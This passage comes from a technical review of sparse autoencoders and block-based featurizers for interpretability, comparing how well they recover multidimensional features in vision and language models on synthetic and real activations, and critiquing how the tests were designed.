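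This can happen with new data as well. Ten horizontal lines spaced 0.1 apart in a unit square can be joined into one winding path of length 10.9 that passes within 0.05 of every point in the square. One number, the position along the path, can therefore describe a two-dimensional feature quite accurately, although nearby points on neighbouring lines can have very different numbers. A linear decoder can't do this because a single latent always traces a straight line.

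### Independence does not identify the latents

Requiring the latents to be statistically independent, as ICA does, isn't enough to rule out such codes when the decoder is nonlinear. With a linear decoder it often is. If there are as many latents as dimensions and at most one has a normal distribution, independence determines the directions up to their order, sign and scale.

To see why, we can plot two independent standard normal latents as a point in a plane, then rotate each point about the origin by 90 degrees times its distance from the origin. The point $(1, 0)$ moves to $(0, 1)$, while $(2, 0)$ moves to $(-2, 0)$. The rotation keeps the points evenly spread around every circle centred on the origin, so the new latents are also independent and standard normal. A decoder that first undoes the rotation gives the same reconstructions as before. If the original latents were the size and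 brightness of an object, each new latent would be a complicated mixture of the two, yet the data give no reason to prefer the original pair. The same construction works for other continuous distributions, since we can convert each latent to a normal one, rotate the points, and convert back.

Sparsity removes some of this freedom. If the second latent is usually zero, the rotation makes both latents nonzero at most distances, so a sparsity penalty would favour the original pair. But the coordinates of a multidimensional latent are active together, so sparsity doesn't constrain how they mix. A flat block still allows any linear change of axes, and a latent with an unrestricted nonlinear decoder allows any smooth relabelling of its coordinates.

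### Bilinear autoencoders

In *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, Thomas Dooms and Ward Gauderis limit the nonlinearity to something that can be analysed exactly. Each of their latents is the product of two linear functions of the activation:

$$f_j(x) = (l_j \cdot x)(r_j \cdot x) = x^\top l_j r_j^\top x .$$

Any weighted sum of such latents has the form $x^\top Q x$ for some matrix $Q$, so a researcher can work out what a group of latents responds to from its weights alone.

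Suppose one latent has $l = r = u$ and another has $l = r = v$, where $u$ and $v$ are perpendicular unit vectors. Their sum is

$$(u \cdot x)^2 + (v \cdot x)^2 = x^\top(uu^\top + vv^\top)x ,$$

which is the squared length of the activation's projection onto the plane of $u$ and $v$, so it detects the plane as the squared norm does in independent subspace analysis. The matrix $uu^\top + vv^\top$ has eigenvalue 1 for every direction in the plane and 0 for every direction perpendicular to it, so its eigenvectors reveal the plane.

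This also works if the latents divide the plane differently. For example, three squared projections onto directions 60 degrees apart add up to 1.5 times the squared length, and the eigenvectors again span the plane. For ReLU latents, a researcher would have to find the group by looking at decoder directions or data. Finding positions in the plane still requires projecting the activations onto it.

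Dooms and Gauderis trained these autoencoders on Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, and inspected about 50 groups of latents. Roughly half showed structure beyond straight lines, such as an off-centre circle for the first digits of a year. They picked their main examples by hand and left causal tests to future work. Two training runs with different random seeds gave reconstruction maps that were more than 99% similar, a figure they could compute exactly from the weights.

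The main drawback of bilinear autoencoders is that the decoder reconstructs the products of all pairs of the activation's entries, rather than the activation itself. For an activation with 1,024 entries, that is about a million numbers. Training avoids storing these products by writing the error in terms of dot products between the latents' weights. But a latent doesn't add a fixed direction to the activation, so there is no steering vector to read from the decoder. The products are also the same for $x$ and $-x$, so they lose the activation's sign. When error was measured on these products, bilinear autoencoders had a lower error at most layers than a TopK SAE with 50 active latents. That comparison favours the bilinear autoencoders, because the SAE was trained to reconstruct the activation itself and because the bilinear autoencoders have no hard limit on how many latents are active.

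### VAEase and its noise gate

Lu and colleagues allow the decoder to be nonlinear and use noise to control how many latents it needs. Their model, VAEase, starts from a variational autoencoder (VAE), whose encoder gives each latent a mean $\mu_j(x)$ and a noise level $\sigma_j(x)$. The decoder receives a random sample,

$$z_j = \mu_j(x) + \sigma_j(x)\,\varepsilon_j, \qquad \varepsilon_j \sim \mathcal{N}(0, 1).$$

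The loss penalizes latents whose distribution differs from a standard normal. A latent that carries no information can have zero penalty if it is pure noise, with $\mu_j = 0$ and $\sigma_j = 1$. A useful latent needs low noise, so it is penalized.

In an ordinary VAE, the noise from unused latents would spoil the reconstruction, so the decoder learns to ignore them. Its weights are the same for every input, which means that a latent that is unused on some inputs tends to become unused on all of them. VAEase instead passes the decoder

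$$\tilde z_j = (1 - \sigma_j(x))\,z_j .$$

The decoder receives zero when $\sigma_j$ is 1 and almost exactly $\mu_j$ when $\sigma_j$ is close to 0. Different inputs can therefore use different latents, as in an SAE.

Noise in the latent also increases reconstruction error for winding curves. If a latent with a range of 1 has to cover the path of length 10.9, noise of 0.01 in the latent moves the reconstruction by about 0.11 along the path. Noise doesn't fully prevent the decoder from using such curves, though. Lu and colleagues cite a proof that a VAE with a powerful enough decoder can fit any finite training set perfectly with one active latent.

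The main theorem concerns data spread over several manifolds with dimensions $r_1, \dots, r_n$, where the model has at least $r_1 + \dots + r_n$ latents and the slopes of its encoder and decoder are bounded. As the decoder's noise level goes to zero, the reconstruction error of the best solutions goes to zero, and the number of active latents on manifold $i$ is $r_i$ for almost every point. An ordinary VAE can't always do this.

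The theorem gives the right number of coordinates but doesn't make them meaningful. It also requires a smooth, invertible map from each manifold to ordinary $r_i$-dimensional space. A circle, the field's standard example, has no such map to a line, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

Lu and colleagues tested the dimension estimates on synthetic data. For each manifold, they averaged how strongly each latent was used and counted the latents whose average was above a threshold.

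| Method | Three flat subspaces | Four curved manifolds |
|---|---|---|
| True dimensions | 4, 4, 4 | 5, 5, 10, 10 |
| VAEase | 5, 4, 4 | 5, 5, 11, 11 |
| SAE with L1 penalty | 10, 11, 8 | 20, 26, 39, 29 |
| TopK SAE | 10, 10, 7 | 10, 12, 18, 19 |
| Ordinary VAE | 13, 13, 13 | 17, 21, 20, 19 |

In the flat case, the TopK SAE used exactly four latents for each point, but different latents for different points in the same subspace. VAEase used nearly the same latents across each subspace. In another test, on artificial digit images constructed to have at most 16 dimensions, VAEase estimated 14.9 dimensions, while two methods based on diffusion models estimated 106 and 170.

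On about two million activations from a Pythia language model, VAEase had a reconstruction error of 39.5 using an average of 22.5 active latents, while a TopK SAE had an error of 45.1 using 30. All the models had linear decoders, so the test didn't involve curved latents, and the improvement came from the noise gate and its training objective. The dictionaries were also unusually small, with 300 latents for 512-dimensional activations, and Lu and colleagues did not examine whether the latents were interpretable.

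## How should sparsity be counted when latents have several dimensions?

Researchers usually compare SAEs at the same number of active latents and prefer the one with the lower reconstruction error. That number is ambiguous when each latent is a block of several dimensions. The SASA model for GPT-2 has 4,096 six-dimensional blocks and keeps 20 per token, so its code can be counted as 20 active blocks or 120 active numbers. Dalili and Mahdavi matched it to SAEs with 120 active latents and the same total of 24,576 directions.

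Neither count gives an entirely fair comparison. An SAE with 20 active latents has only a sixth as many active coefficients as SASA. An SAE with 120 has the same number but more freedom, because it can combine any 120 of its directions, while SASA's directions come in fixed sets of six.

### Reconstruction favours ever larger blocks

A four-dimensional block can represent everything a three-dimensional one can, since it can leave one coordinate at zero. For a fixed number of active blocks, making the blocks larger can therefore lower the minimum achievable error but cannot raise it. In the extreme case, a single 768-dimensional block reproduces every GPT-2 Small activation perfectly without explaining anything about them.

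Fel and colleagues saw this trend in the featurizers they trained on DINOv3. Reconstruction improved whenever they increased the block dimension, the number of blocks, or the number of active blocks, so a fair comparison has to penalize the extra dimensions. Blocks had the largest advantage over single directions in small dictionaries, because a wide dictionary can cover one feature with several small blocks.

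### Measuring a code in bits

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose measuring that cost in bits. Imagine that a sender and a receiver both have the decoder, and the sender wants to transmit an activation. The sender only has to say which latents are active and what their values are. With $L_0$ active latents out of $D$, and $B$ bits for each value, this takes at most about

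$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

bits. This number is the description length, apart from the one-off cost of sending the decoder. For a published GPT-2 SAE with 65 active latents out of 25,000, and 7 bits per value, it comes to 1,405 bits per token. Sending the 768 entries of the activation directly at the same precision takes 5,376 bits.

Extremely sparse codes can also require many bits. A dictionary with one entry for every possible 128-token text would need only one active latent, but identifying that latent takes about 2,000 bits. (The paper gives 13,993, apparently because it multiplies the two terms in the brackets instead of adding them.) The comparison somewhat favors the SAE, because it explained only 93% of the variance while the other two codes are exact.

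Ayonrinde and colleagues trained SAEs of different widths on handwritten digits, all with the same reconstruction error. The widest and sparsest SAEs learned near-copies of whole digits, and the narrowest learned small fragments. The SAE with the shortest description length learned pen strokes that many digits share.

Minimising description length can also avoid unnecessary latents that minimising the number of active latents would add. Suppose two features are each present on 10% of inputs, independently of each other, and an SAE adds a third latent that replaces the other two on inputs containing both features. The average number of active latents falls from 0.20 to 0.19, but the description length rises from 0.94 to 0.95 bits per input if we encode each latent's on-off state separately.

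### The cost of a block code

Fel and colleagues extend this approach to blocks. If $k$ of $G$ blocks are active, the number of bits needed to send the activation $x$ with a permitted error $\delta$ is

$$L_\delta(x) = \log_2\binom{G}{k} + L_\delta(z) + L_\delta(r) + \frac{1}{N}L(D).$$

The four terms count the bits needed to identify the active blocks, send their coordinates $z$, correct the residual $r$ that the blocks leave unexplained, and send the dictionary $D$ once for all $N$ activations. Including the residual puts every model at the same accuracy, so a model with poor reconstruction needs more bits for corrections. The dictionary term is small when there is plenty of data. For a dictionary of SASA's size and 300 million tokens, it adds less than one bit per token.

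Most of the bits that blocks save come from the index, the part of the message that identifies which blocks are active. There are about $2^{179}$ ways to choose 20 blocks out of 4,096, so the index takes 179 bits. By comparison, choosing 120 individual latents out of 24,576 takes 1,089 bits.

The coordinates still have to be sent. The table counts 7 bits for each nonnegative latent, as in the GPT-2 example, and 8 bits for each block coordinate, which also needs a sign. It doesn't count the bits for the residual or the dictionary.

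| Active units | Index | Values | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 of 4,096 six-dimensional blocks | 179 | 960 | 1,139 |
| 120 of 24,576 single latents | 1,089 | 840 | 1,929 |
| 20 of 24,576 single latents | 231 | 140 | 371 |

At this precision, 20 six-dimensional blocks take 1,139 bits, enough to encode about 67 active latents in an SAE of this width. That is far from both the number of blocks (20) and the number of coordinates (120). With 16-bit coordinates, the equivalent rises to about 85 latents, because the values then make up more of the total.

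Statisticians had already used bits to measure structured sparsity. *Learning with Structured Sparsity* (Huang, Zhang and Metaxas, 2009) defines a signal's complexity as its number of nonzero coefficients plus the bits needed to specify their positions, and shows that signals with low complexity are easier to estimate. The framework can use fewer bits for more likely patterns of nonzero coefficients, and it includes group sparsity as a special case.

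### How accurate does the reconstruction need to be?

The result depends on the permitted error $\delta$. If $\delta$ is very small, most of the bits encode details that the network may never use. Fel and colleagues therefore set $\delta$ by measuring how much error three vision tasks can tolerate.

They rounded DINOv3 activations more and more coarsely and passed them to linear classifiers and predictors trained on the original activations. Object recognition and image-region labelling were almost unaffected until the rounded activations preserved only about 80% of the variance. Depth estimation needed about 90% to keep 95% of its accuracy. The permitted error is therefore about 20% of the variance for the first two tasks and about 10% for depth estimation.

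Rounding spreads its error over all the entries of an activation, while a dictionary's error falls on whatever its blocks fail to cover, so a 20% error from a dictionary could harm a task more or less than a 20% rounding error. Deshpande (2026), in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, proves that two reconstructions with equal squared error and equally sparse codes can preserve different linear readouts, which are quantities that a linear model can predict from the activation. On GPT-2 Small, a modified training objective reduced the average distortion of such readouts by about 11%, with almost no change in reconstruction error. Deshpande refits the linear model to each reconstruction, whereas the vision test kept it fixed, but in both cases the error percentage alone doesn't show which information was lost.

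### The DINOv3 sweep

Fel and colleagues trained each of their three designs in 96 configurations on activations from the last layer of DINOv3. The block dimension $b$ ranged from 1 to 32, the number of blocks from 4,096 to 32,768, and the number of active blocks from 8 to 64. They left out combinations with more than 160,000 directions or more than 400 active coordinates.

At the 20% error level, the Grassmannian design had its shortest descriptions with blocks of two to four dimensions. The best dimension fell slightly as the number of blocks grew. For the vanilla design, the best dimension ranged from one (a single direction) to three, depending on the configuration. The Group Lasso design could use larger blocks but left more for the residual to correct.

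Fel and colleagues suggest that the vanilla design gains less from large blocks because its free dictionary can already spread structure over several blocks. The formula may also contribute, because it measures the variance of a block's coordinates rather than the variance of the block's contribution to the activation. The vanilla design limits the total squared length of a block's directions to one. If a block has four perpendicular directions of equal length, each can be at most half a unit long, so the coordinates must be at least twice as large as with unit directions to make the same contribution. At high precision, this adds at least one bit per coordinate without describing anything new. The Grassmannian design avoids this because its directions have length one for any block dimension.

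The main comparison also doesn't test the saving on the index. It varies the block dimension while keeping the number of blocks and the number of active blocks fixed, so the index takes the same number of bits throughout. It shows that giving each block a second or third coordinate usually saved more bits on the residual than were needed to send the extra coordinate. The SAEs in the sweep had at most 64 active latents, while the block designs could have up to 384 active coordinates, so an SAE with more active latents might have done better.

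The sweep does include some pairs of configurations that match in both total directions and active coordinates. For example, one configuration has 16 of 4,096 four-dimensional blocks active, and another has 64 of 16,384 single latents active. The index takes 148 bits for the blocks and 600 for the SAE, so the SAE would have to save 452 bits elsewhere to match the blocks. Comparing such pairs would test block sparsity more directly.

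### How many dimensions does a block use?

A block doesn't have to use all its dimensions. To measure how many it uses, Fel and colleagues computed the stable rank of each block's codes, which is 1 if the codes vary along only one direction and $b$ if they vary equally along all $b$. The average levelled off at around three, even for 16-dimensional blocks. In a blog post on the work, they describe most concepts in these vision models as two- to four-dimensional, based on an average over about 32,000 blocks, but say they "would not call this a final answer".

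Another measure from the same study, effective rank, gives a much larger number. It is based on entropy and gives more weight to directions with little variation. For the Grassmannian and vanilla designs, it was 60% to 66% of the available dimensions at $b = 16$, or about ten. These blocks therefore seem to have a few strong directions and many weaker ones, which could be part of the concept or noise. In the Group Lasso design, the effective rank was only about 17%, or fewer than three of the 16 dimensions. Fel and colleagues attribute this to shrinkage, which concentrates each block on a few directions.

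Neither measure gives the number of coordinates needed to describe a concept. A circle, for example, has a stable rank of two but needs only one coordinate. A block may also contain just part of a feature, as Jerpelea and Ananthram found for most features in DINOv3, or combine several unrelated features.

### What does the bit count assume?

The formula gives a coordinate with variance $\sigma^2$ a cost of

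$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\!\left(1 + \frac{\sigma^2}{\delta}\right)$$

bits, which is close to the cost of a Gaussian variable when $\sigma^2$ is much larger than $\delta$. But a block that contains a circle produces codes that are far from Gaussian. With a permitted error of 1% of the variance, the formula gives the circle's two coordinates a cost of 6.7 bits. Dividing the circle into 19 equal arcs and sending the number of the arc achieves the same accuracy with 4.2 bits. At 20% error the gap is smaller, 2.6 bits against 2. The formula therefore gives a block no credit for containing a clean curve instead of a shapeless cloud, although finding such curves is one of the main reasons for using blocks.

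The index term treats every combination of blocks or latents as equally likely. If an SAE has split a feature over six latents that always fire together, a better code could give all six a single short label. Under the formula, the sender must identify all six separately, so some of the apparent advantage of blocks comes from ignoring regularities in which SAE latents fire together.

How a model's output is encoded can matter just as much. For instance, sending an MFA's probabilities for all its regions takes many bits. When Fel and colleagues kept only the most probable region, the description became much shorter and reconstruction hardly changed.

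The best block dimension is also uncertain. The description length changes little near its minimum, and the sweep tested only a few values of $b$. With 32,768 blocks, the limit on total directions allowed only block dimensions of one to four. Fel and colleagues chose the smooth formula above partly because it made the best dimension less sensitive to $\delta$. They treat the general advantage of blocks as reliable, but not any particular best dimension.

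All these results come from one layer of one vision model. Visual concepts might be roughly three-dimensional because images show a three-dimensional world. If so, we could infer little from these results about concepts such as grammar or weekdays. Fel and colleagues suspect that block sparsity, applied directly to language or video, would poorly match the structure of those representations.

### Are shorter descriptions easier to understand?

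A short description, such as a compressed file, can be very hard to read. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore add a second requirement, independent additivity, which means that we can understand each feature separately and combine the explanations. Linear decoders satisfy this for blocks as well as for single directions, although we still have to interpret the coordinates within a block together.

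Like the group lasso penalty, description length can be lower when unrelated features share a block. Suppose two one-dimensional features share a two-dimensional block instead of having separate blocks. When both are present, one fewer block is active, which shortens the index by about 7.7 bits if about 20 of 4,096 blocks are active. When only one is present, the shared block has an unnecessary coordinate, which adds 8 bits at the precision used in the table. Sharing a block therefore gives the shorter description if the two features appear together somewhat more often than one appears alone.

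Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, study the same problem for single directions. In a simplified model where concepts are perpendicular and either present or absent, they find that the best SAE merges two concepts into one latent when the concepts occur together often enough, relative to how often one occurs without the other. Keeping them separate then increases the number of active latents or the reconstruction error. Their theory counts active latents, not bits, but the two-feature example above behaves similarly. If the two features appear together on 8% of inputs instead of 1%, adding a latent for the combination reduces the bits needed from 0.94 to 0.69.

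Measuring interpretability directly would help, but the available metrics may not be good enough. Mencattini and colleagues reason that a valid measure of mixed concepts should tend to improve as an SAE is allowed more active latents and more error. They checked nine common metrics on published SAEs for Google's Gemma language models. AutoInterp, which tests whether a language model's explanation of a latent predicts when it is active, worsened instead in 89% of the relevant pairs of TopK SAEs. Even the best metric worsened in 35%, compared with the 50% expected by chance. However, their reasoning relies on a theorem about the best possible SAE for each budget of active latents and error. A trained SAE may fall short of that, so these results don't prove that the metrics are wrong.

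## Do these designs recover geometry that is already known?

Block designs recover known shapes well on synthetic data that match their assumptions. The evidence from real vision models is promising but more limited. Description length can show that a code is compact, but not that its blocks match the features that produced the data. Researchers can check for that match directly if they build the data or control a network's inputs.

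### Planted manifolds

Fel and colleagues built a benchmark from the additive mixture of manifolds by planting 128 features in a 128-dimensional space. Half are line segments. The rest are circles, disks, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, helices and Swiss rolls (rolled-up sheets), which each span two or three dimensions. A random map places each shape in the space without stretching it. The dimensions of the features add up to about 240, so their subspaces can't all be perpendicular.

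Each shape is centred on the origin and rescaled to the same average size. Otherwise a Swiss roll, whose coordinates reach about 14, would dominate the reconstruction error, and a featurizer might treat a circle of radius 1 as noise. Each data point is the sum of random points on four randomly chosen features, with no noise added. The training set has 300,000 points and the test set has 100,000.

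Since every feature's contribution is known, each feature can have its own score. For feature $i$, Fel and colleagues find the block whose activity best predicts when the feature is present. On the test points where it is present, they compare the true contribution $m_i$ with the block's contribution $\hat m_i$:

$$R^2(i) = 1 - \frac{\sum \|m_i - \hat m_i\|_2^2}{\sum \|m_i - \bar m_i\|_2^2},$$

where $\bar m_i$ is the feature's average contribution. A perfect match scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. For the SAE, they use as many latents as the feature has dimensions and choose the ones that fit best. As a ceiling, they fit each data point by least squares using the true subspaces of its active features.

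| Method | Average score | Score after repair |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | 0.99 | |
| Three BSF variants | 0.93 to 0.97 | |
| SMixAE | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| TopK SAE | 0.53 | |
| MFA | 0.38 | 0.88 |

The SAE's score is low even for a method with one-dimensional latents. The best single direction captures at least half the variance of a shape that spans two dimensions, and at least a third if the shape spans three. So one well-placed signed latent per feature, active at the right times, would average about 0.69 or more. The trained SAE scored lower because it spread the features over many latents, so no small set of latents isolated one feature. The score doesn't measure how well the SAE reconstructed the whole activation.

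The SMixAE paper had already reported that the method fails on this kind of data. To fix this, Fel and colleagues removed the LeakyReLU so that codes could be fully signed, and selected a fixed number of experts for each data point instead of applying the limit across a batch. These changes give SMixAE the same selection rule as the vanilla BSF.

The MFA needed a larger change, because a weighted average of regions can't represent a sum of features. The share of variance it explained in the whole activation levelled off at about 47%. The repaired version keeps the learned subspaces but discards the MFA's probabilities. For each data point, it selects the few subspaces that fit best and finds all their coordinates together by least squares, optionally after some further training. The improvement from 0.38 to 0.88 suggests that the MFA had learned many useful subspaces and failed mainly in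 how it combined them. But the repaired version has to solve a small optimisation problem for every data point, while the BSFs use a single pass through the encoder.

### How demanding is the benchmark?

The benchmark's data match the assumption behind the block designs almost exactly. Every activation is a sum of a few features, every feature fits in three dimensions, and features appear independently. The vanilla BSF's best setting had 256 four-dimensional blocks with four active at a time, so there was a block for every active feature, and each block had enough dimensions to hold any feature. Fel and colleagues chose the best setting of each method from a sweep, which is impossible on real activations because the true geometry is unknown.

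Centring the shapes also helps signed codes, because a rectified code has trouble representing a feature that is equally likely to lie on either side of the origin. Many real features may only ever be positive, so removing SMixAE's LeakyReLU could help less on real activations. The result mainly tests whether training works when the assumption holds, and provides little evidence about whether the assumption holds in a real network.

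Training can fall short even then. Jerpelea and Ananthram, who found that features often split between two blocks, got an average score of 0.77 with one fixed setting of the Grassmannian variant, compared with 0.36 for individual latents of an SAE with the same number of parameters. Neither score changed when some features tended to appear together. Line segments, spheres, helices and tori were nearly always recovered well. Recovery of the other shapes, including circles, disks and Swiss rolls, varied between training runs. The inconsistency on circles is a little worrying because they are the standard example in this literature.

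*Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* reran the benchmark with its own method, which uses labels during training. Every feature's assigned block scored above 0.90 in every run. So gradient descent can find an arrangement with one good block per feature when it has labels, but it may not find one without them.

The score also does little to penalise blocks that combine unrelated features, so a high score shows that a block contains a feature, but not that it contains only that feature. Jerpelea and Ananthram saw single blocks that held up to three line segments. If a three-dimensional block held three perpendicular segments, a researcher inspecting it would see three unrelated features, but the block would still score about 0.95 on each segment. When one segment is present, each of the others is present with probability 3/127, or about 2.4%, so together the other two add an error of only about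 5% of the variance.

### Subspaces of different sizes

Dalili and Mahdavi planted larger features, with up to 16 dimensions, to test what happens when fewer numbers can be active. A TopK SAE with 64 active latents kept features fairly compact, but one with 32 spread 16-dimensional features over hundreds of latents. They trained SASA on the same data, with the same total of 4,096 directions.

SASA's 64 active numbers came from four active blocks of 16 dimensions each. One block was enough for features of up to 12 dimensions, and 16-dimensional features took 1.2 blocks on average. SASA explained slightly more of each feature's variance than the SAE did, except for one-dimensional features, where it explained 97.8% and the SAE explained 99.5%.

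With the smaller budget, SASA had four active blocks of eight dimensions each, so the largest features no longer fit in one block.

| Feature dimension | SAE latents per feature | SASA blocks per feature | Variance explained, SAE | Variance explained, SASA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 99.6% | 91.6% |
| 4 | 8.0 | 1.0 | 98.5% | 96.0% |
| 8 | 15.0 | 1.0 | 96.7% | 97.6% |
| 12 | 22.7 | 2.0 | 94.3% | 84.1% |
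| 16 | 646.8 | 2.1 | 47.1% | 83.0% |

SASA avoided the collapse at 16 dimensions by using about two blocks, the minimum possible. But it was clearly worse at 12 dimensions and at one, probably because four features are present at a time and only four blocks can be active. If a large feature takes two blocks, the remaining two are too few for the other three features. The SAE can divide its 32 latents more flexibly, using only as many as each small feature needs.

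The two counts in the table measure different things. For the SAE, Dalili and Mahdavi counted the latents that account for 90% of a feature's reconstruction. For SASA, they counted the blocks whose combined span covers 90% of the feature's subspace. If two blocks both spanned the whole subspace and each handled half of the inputs, the SASA count could still be one. So the experiment shows that blocks find the right subspaces, but it could miss some kinds of splitting.

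This experiment did not use the nuclear-norm penalty. The theorem that SASA favors a single block for each feature depends on that penalty, so it can't explain these results. Wide blocks alone seem to be enough, at least on these data.

In their separate test of the penalty, Dalili and Mahdavi measured a block's effective rank as the number of singular values of its reconstruction map needed to reach 90% of the sum of their squares. Without the penalty, blocks for eight-dimensional features had a rank of 8.1 and blocks for one-dimensional features had a rank of 7.1, so the rank barely reflected the feature's dimension. The penalty makes the rank more informative and slightly lowers the variance explained, from 98.3% to 97.2%, but a block for a one-dimensional feature still appears to have four dimensions. This is a reason for caution about the estimate that concepts in DINOv3 have two to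 four dimensions. That estimate uses a different measure, which researchers could calibrate with the same kind of test.

Dalili and Mahdavi also trained small dictionaries of 256 directions on a noisy circle, sphere and helix. One four-dimensional SASA block responded across the whole of each shape. The latents of TopK and BatchTopK SAEs each responded to a local stretch, even though four could be active at once and no shape spans more than three dimensions. In the larger experiment, by contrast, TopK behaved more like a basis when its budget was large. The small dictionaries had far more latents than they needed, which may have made tiling easier. Tiling therefore seems to depend on more than whether an SAE's budget exceeds the feature's dimension.

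### Curves in InceptionV1

The image classifier InceptionV1 has neurons that respond to curved lines, each over a narrow range of orientations. Cammarata and colleagues described these curve detectors in 2020. In 2024, Gorton used SAEs to find detectors for orientations that the neurons didn't cover. Covering the full circle of orientations takes a set of detectors, whether they are neurons or SAE latents.

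Fel and colleagues trained a Grassmannian BSF with 16-dimensional blocks on the same network, then showed the network synthetic curves at every orientation. One block was active for all the orientations. This is good evidence that a single block can represent a feature that other methods split up, in a network that wasn't designed for the purpose.

The block's contribution $m(\theta)$ traces a closed curve as the orientation $\theta$ goes from 0 to 360 degrees. Any such curve is a sum of harmonics:

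$$m(\theta) = \bar m + \sum_{\omega \ge 1}\left(a_\omega \cos\omega\theta + b_\omega \sin\omega\theta\right).$$

Harmonic $\omega$ completes $\omega$ cycles as the image rotates once. The first harmonic distinguishes all orientations of a curve, while the second repeats every 180 degrees and the third every 120 degrees. These three harmonics accounted for 59%, 18% and 12% of the block's variance.

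Harmonics can describe any closed curve, including random noise, so some variance in the higher ones proves little. As a null test, Fel and colleagues kept the first harmonic of the block's input response, replaced the rest with random noise of the same total strength, and passed the result through the trained block. The second and third harmonics then each held about 0.04% of the variance, hundreds of times less than in the real response. When the input was the first harmonic without noise, the higher harmonics held no variance, so the block doesn't create them by itself.

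The test rules out noise, but the harmonics could still have a simpler origin. If every curve detector had the same bell-shaped response around its preferred orientation, with a standard deviation of 20 degrees, the responses would contain higher harmonics because a narrow bell isn't a pure cosine. The harmonics' shares would not depend on the preferred orientation. The last column of the table gives the shares for such a population.

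| Harmonic | Network's raw response | Recovered by the block | Null with noise | Bell-shaped detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43.6% | 58.9% | 65.6% | 43.4% |
| 2 | 25.9% | 18.3% | 0.04% | 30.1% |
| 3 | 16.8% | 12.0% | 0.04% | 16.4% |
| 4 | 7.4% | 7.2% | 0.04% | 7.0% |

The bell-shaped detectors come close to the network's raw response, but I chose the 20-degree width as an illustration, not from measurements of the neurons.

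 The harmonics may therefore be another description of the narrow tuning that was already known from the neurons.

In their blog post, Fel and colleagues go further and interpret the harmonics as symmetries that the model has learned. They point to neurons that respond equally to a curve and to the same curve rotated by 180 degrees, and argue that these neurons depend on the second harmonic. The second harmonic does have this symmetry. A stronger test would be to remove it from the activations and see whether those neurons stop responding while the ordinary curve detectors continue.

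The first harmonic also has a larger share in the block than in the network's own response, and the second and third have smaller shares. Some of the higher harmonics must therefore be in other blocks or in the reconstruction error, so this block doesn't contain the whole curve feature.

### Sunlight and shadow in DINOv3

Fel and colleagues ran a similar check on DINOv3, a modern network. They rendered twelve 3D models, including a bunny, a cow and a teapot, while moving a simulated sun around and above them. They then ranked the blocks of a BSF trained on the network by how closely each block's contribution varied with the lighting across all twelve models.

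The norm of one block followed the amount of sunlight reaching the object, at every sun height tested, and the norm of another followed the amount of cast shadow. Both blocks were active on every model, so they seem to represent lighting rather than a particular object. Jerpelea and Ananthram report a similar result with synthetic images, finding dedicated blocks for colour, position, orientation, spatial frequency and shape, though they give few details.

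This is decent evidence that DINOv3 represents lighting separately from objects, but weaker evidence for blocks. The amount of sunlight is a single number, so a single direction could track it too. Fel and colleagues expect that an SAE would split lighting into many latents for different regions and intensities, but they don't report running the same search on an SAE. The sun's compass direction would be a better test because it forms a circle. If position within one block predicted the sun's compass direction for objects not used to select the block, a single SAE latent couldn't match it.

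### Vision results without a known answer

Nobody knows which features DINOv3 uses for ordinary photographs, so Fel and colleagues used indirect measures. One is how well a single block detects one of the thousand object classes in ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. For each class and block, they used the labels to fit a direction inside the block, took the highest value along it over the 196 patches of an image, and chose the threshold with the best F1 score. They then kept the best block for each class. Blocks detected classes better than single directions at every number of active units, and larger blocks did better than smaller ones.

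Part of this advantage comes from the procedure, which uses the labels to select the best direction within a four-dimensional block, while an SAE latent has only one direction. At the same number of active units, the block design also has four times as many active values. One could separate these effects by also fitting a direction to small groups of SAE latents.

*Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* measured how much of the difference between a labelled object and its surroundings a single block reconstructs in DINOv3. With 4,096 blocks, a block reconstructed 21% in a vanilla BSF and 43% in one trained with object labels, which explained slightly less of the total variance (77% against 80%). Even with labels, then, a single block missed most of the difference. However, the network's own concepts needn't match the labels, and a block for "fur" could still be a good feature.

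Another measure is the smoothness of the map showing where a feature is active in an image. Objects and lighting usually cover connected regions, so the map should have few abrupt changes. Fel and colleagues took the eight strongest features in each image, scaled their maps to the same total energy, and added up the differences between neighbouring patches. With 64 active units, four-dimensional blocks gave maps about five times as smooth as single directions did.

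Blocks have a built-in advantage here too. Suppose a feature moves around a circle, as $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$, from one side of an object to the other. The block's norm is 1 everywhere, so its map is flat, while the map of either coordinate alone rises and falls. The measure also favours features that cover large areas. After scaling, an isolated active patch scores 4, and a feature that evenly covers half the image scores about 1.4. The smoother maps are consistent with blocks gathering the pieces of a feature, but any method that pools several directions would produce some of the effect. Randomly grouped SAE latents would be a useful comparison.

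Steering tests whether a block affects what a model produces. Fel and colleagues trained a Grassmannian BSF with 16-dimensional blocks on the image generator SDXL and found a block for pretzels. They asked SDXL for a pretzel and held the block at a chosen value during four steps of generation. Different values gave pretzels with different twists and braids, and nearby values tended to give similar ones. They also point to gradual changes in the angle of the brim in a grid of hats and in the pattern of the milk in a grid of coffee cups.

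The evidence is mainly these example images. The prompt already asks for a pretzel, so the block only has to change which pretzel appears, and many other changes to the activations might also do that. Fel and colleagues argue that staying in the densely filled part of a block keeps the images realistic, whereas an arbitrary direction might degrade them. They say this follows from their assumptions and could be computed, but they don't report a measurement. Comparing the quality and smoothness of the block's images with those produced using SAE latents, and using random subspaces with changes of the same size, would show how much of the control comes from the learned block.

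## Do they explain language models better than standard sparse autoencoders?

On some measures they do, but they often reconstruct activations less well, and several of the tests are designed in ways that favour them. The most detailed results on language models are for SASA, whose latents are blocks, and the MFA, whose units are local regions. Francel designed SMixAE for language models, but the scores Fel and colleagues report for it are from synthetic data. VAEase, the noise-gated model of Lu and colleagues, did well on language model activations, but each of its latents there was a single direction.

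### SASA against three kinds of SAE

Dalili and Mahdavi trained SASA and three kinds of SAE on the same layer of GPT-2 Small. Every model had 24,576 directions and about 120 active numbers per token. They trained each one three times, using a different random seed and 300 million tokens of web text each time. The setups weren't quite matched, because SASA received normalised activations and a gradual increase in learning rate at the start, while the SAEs received neither.

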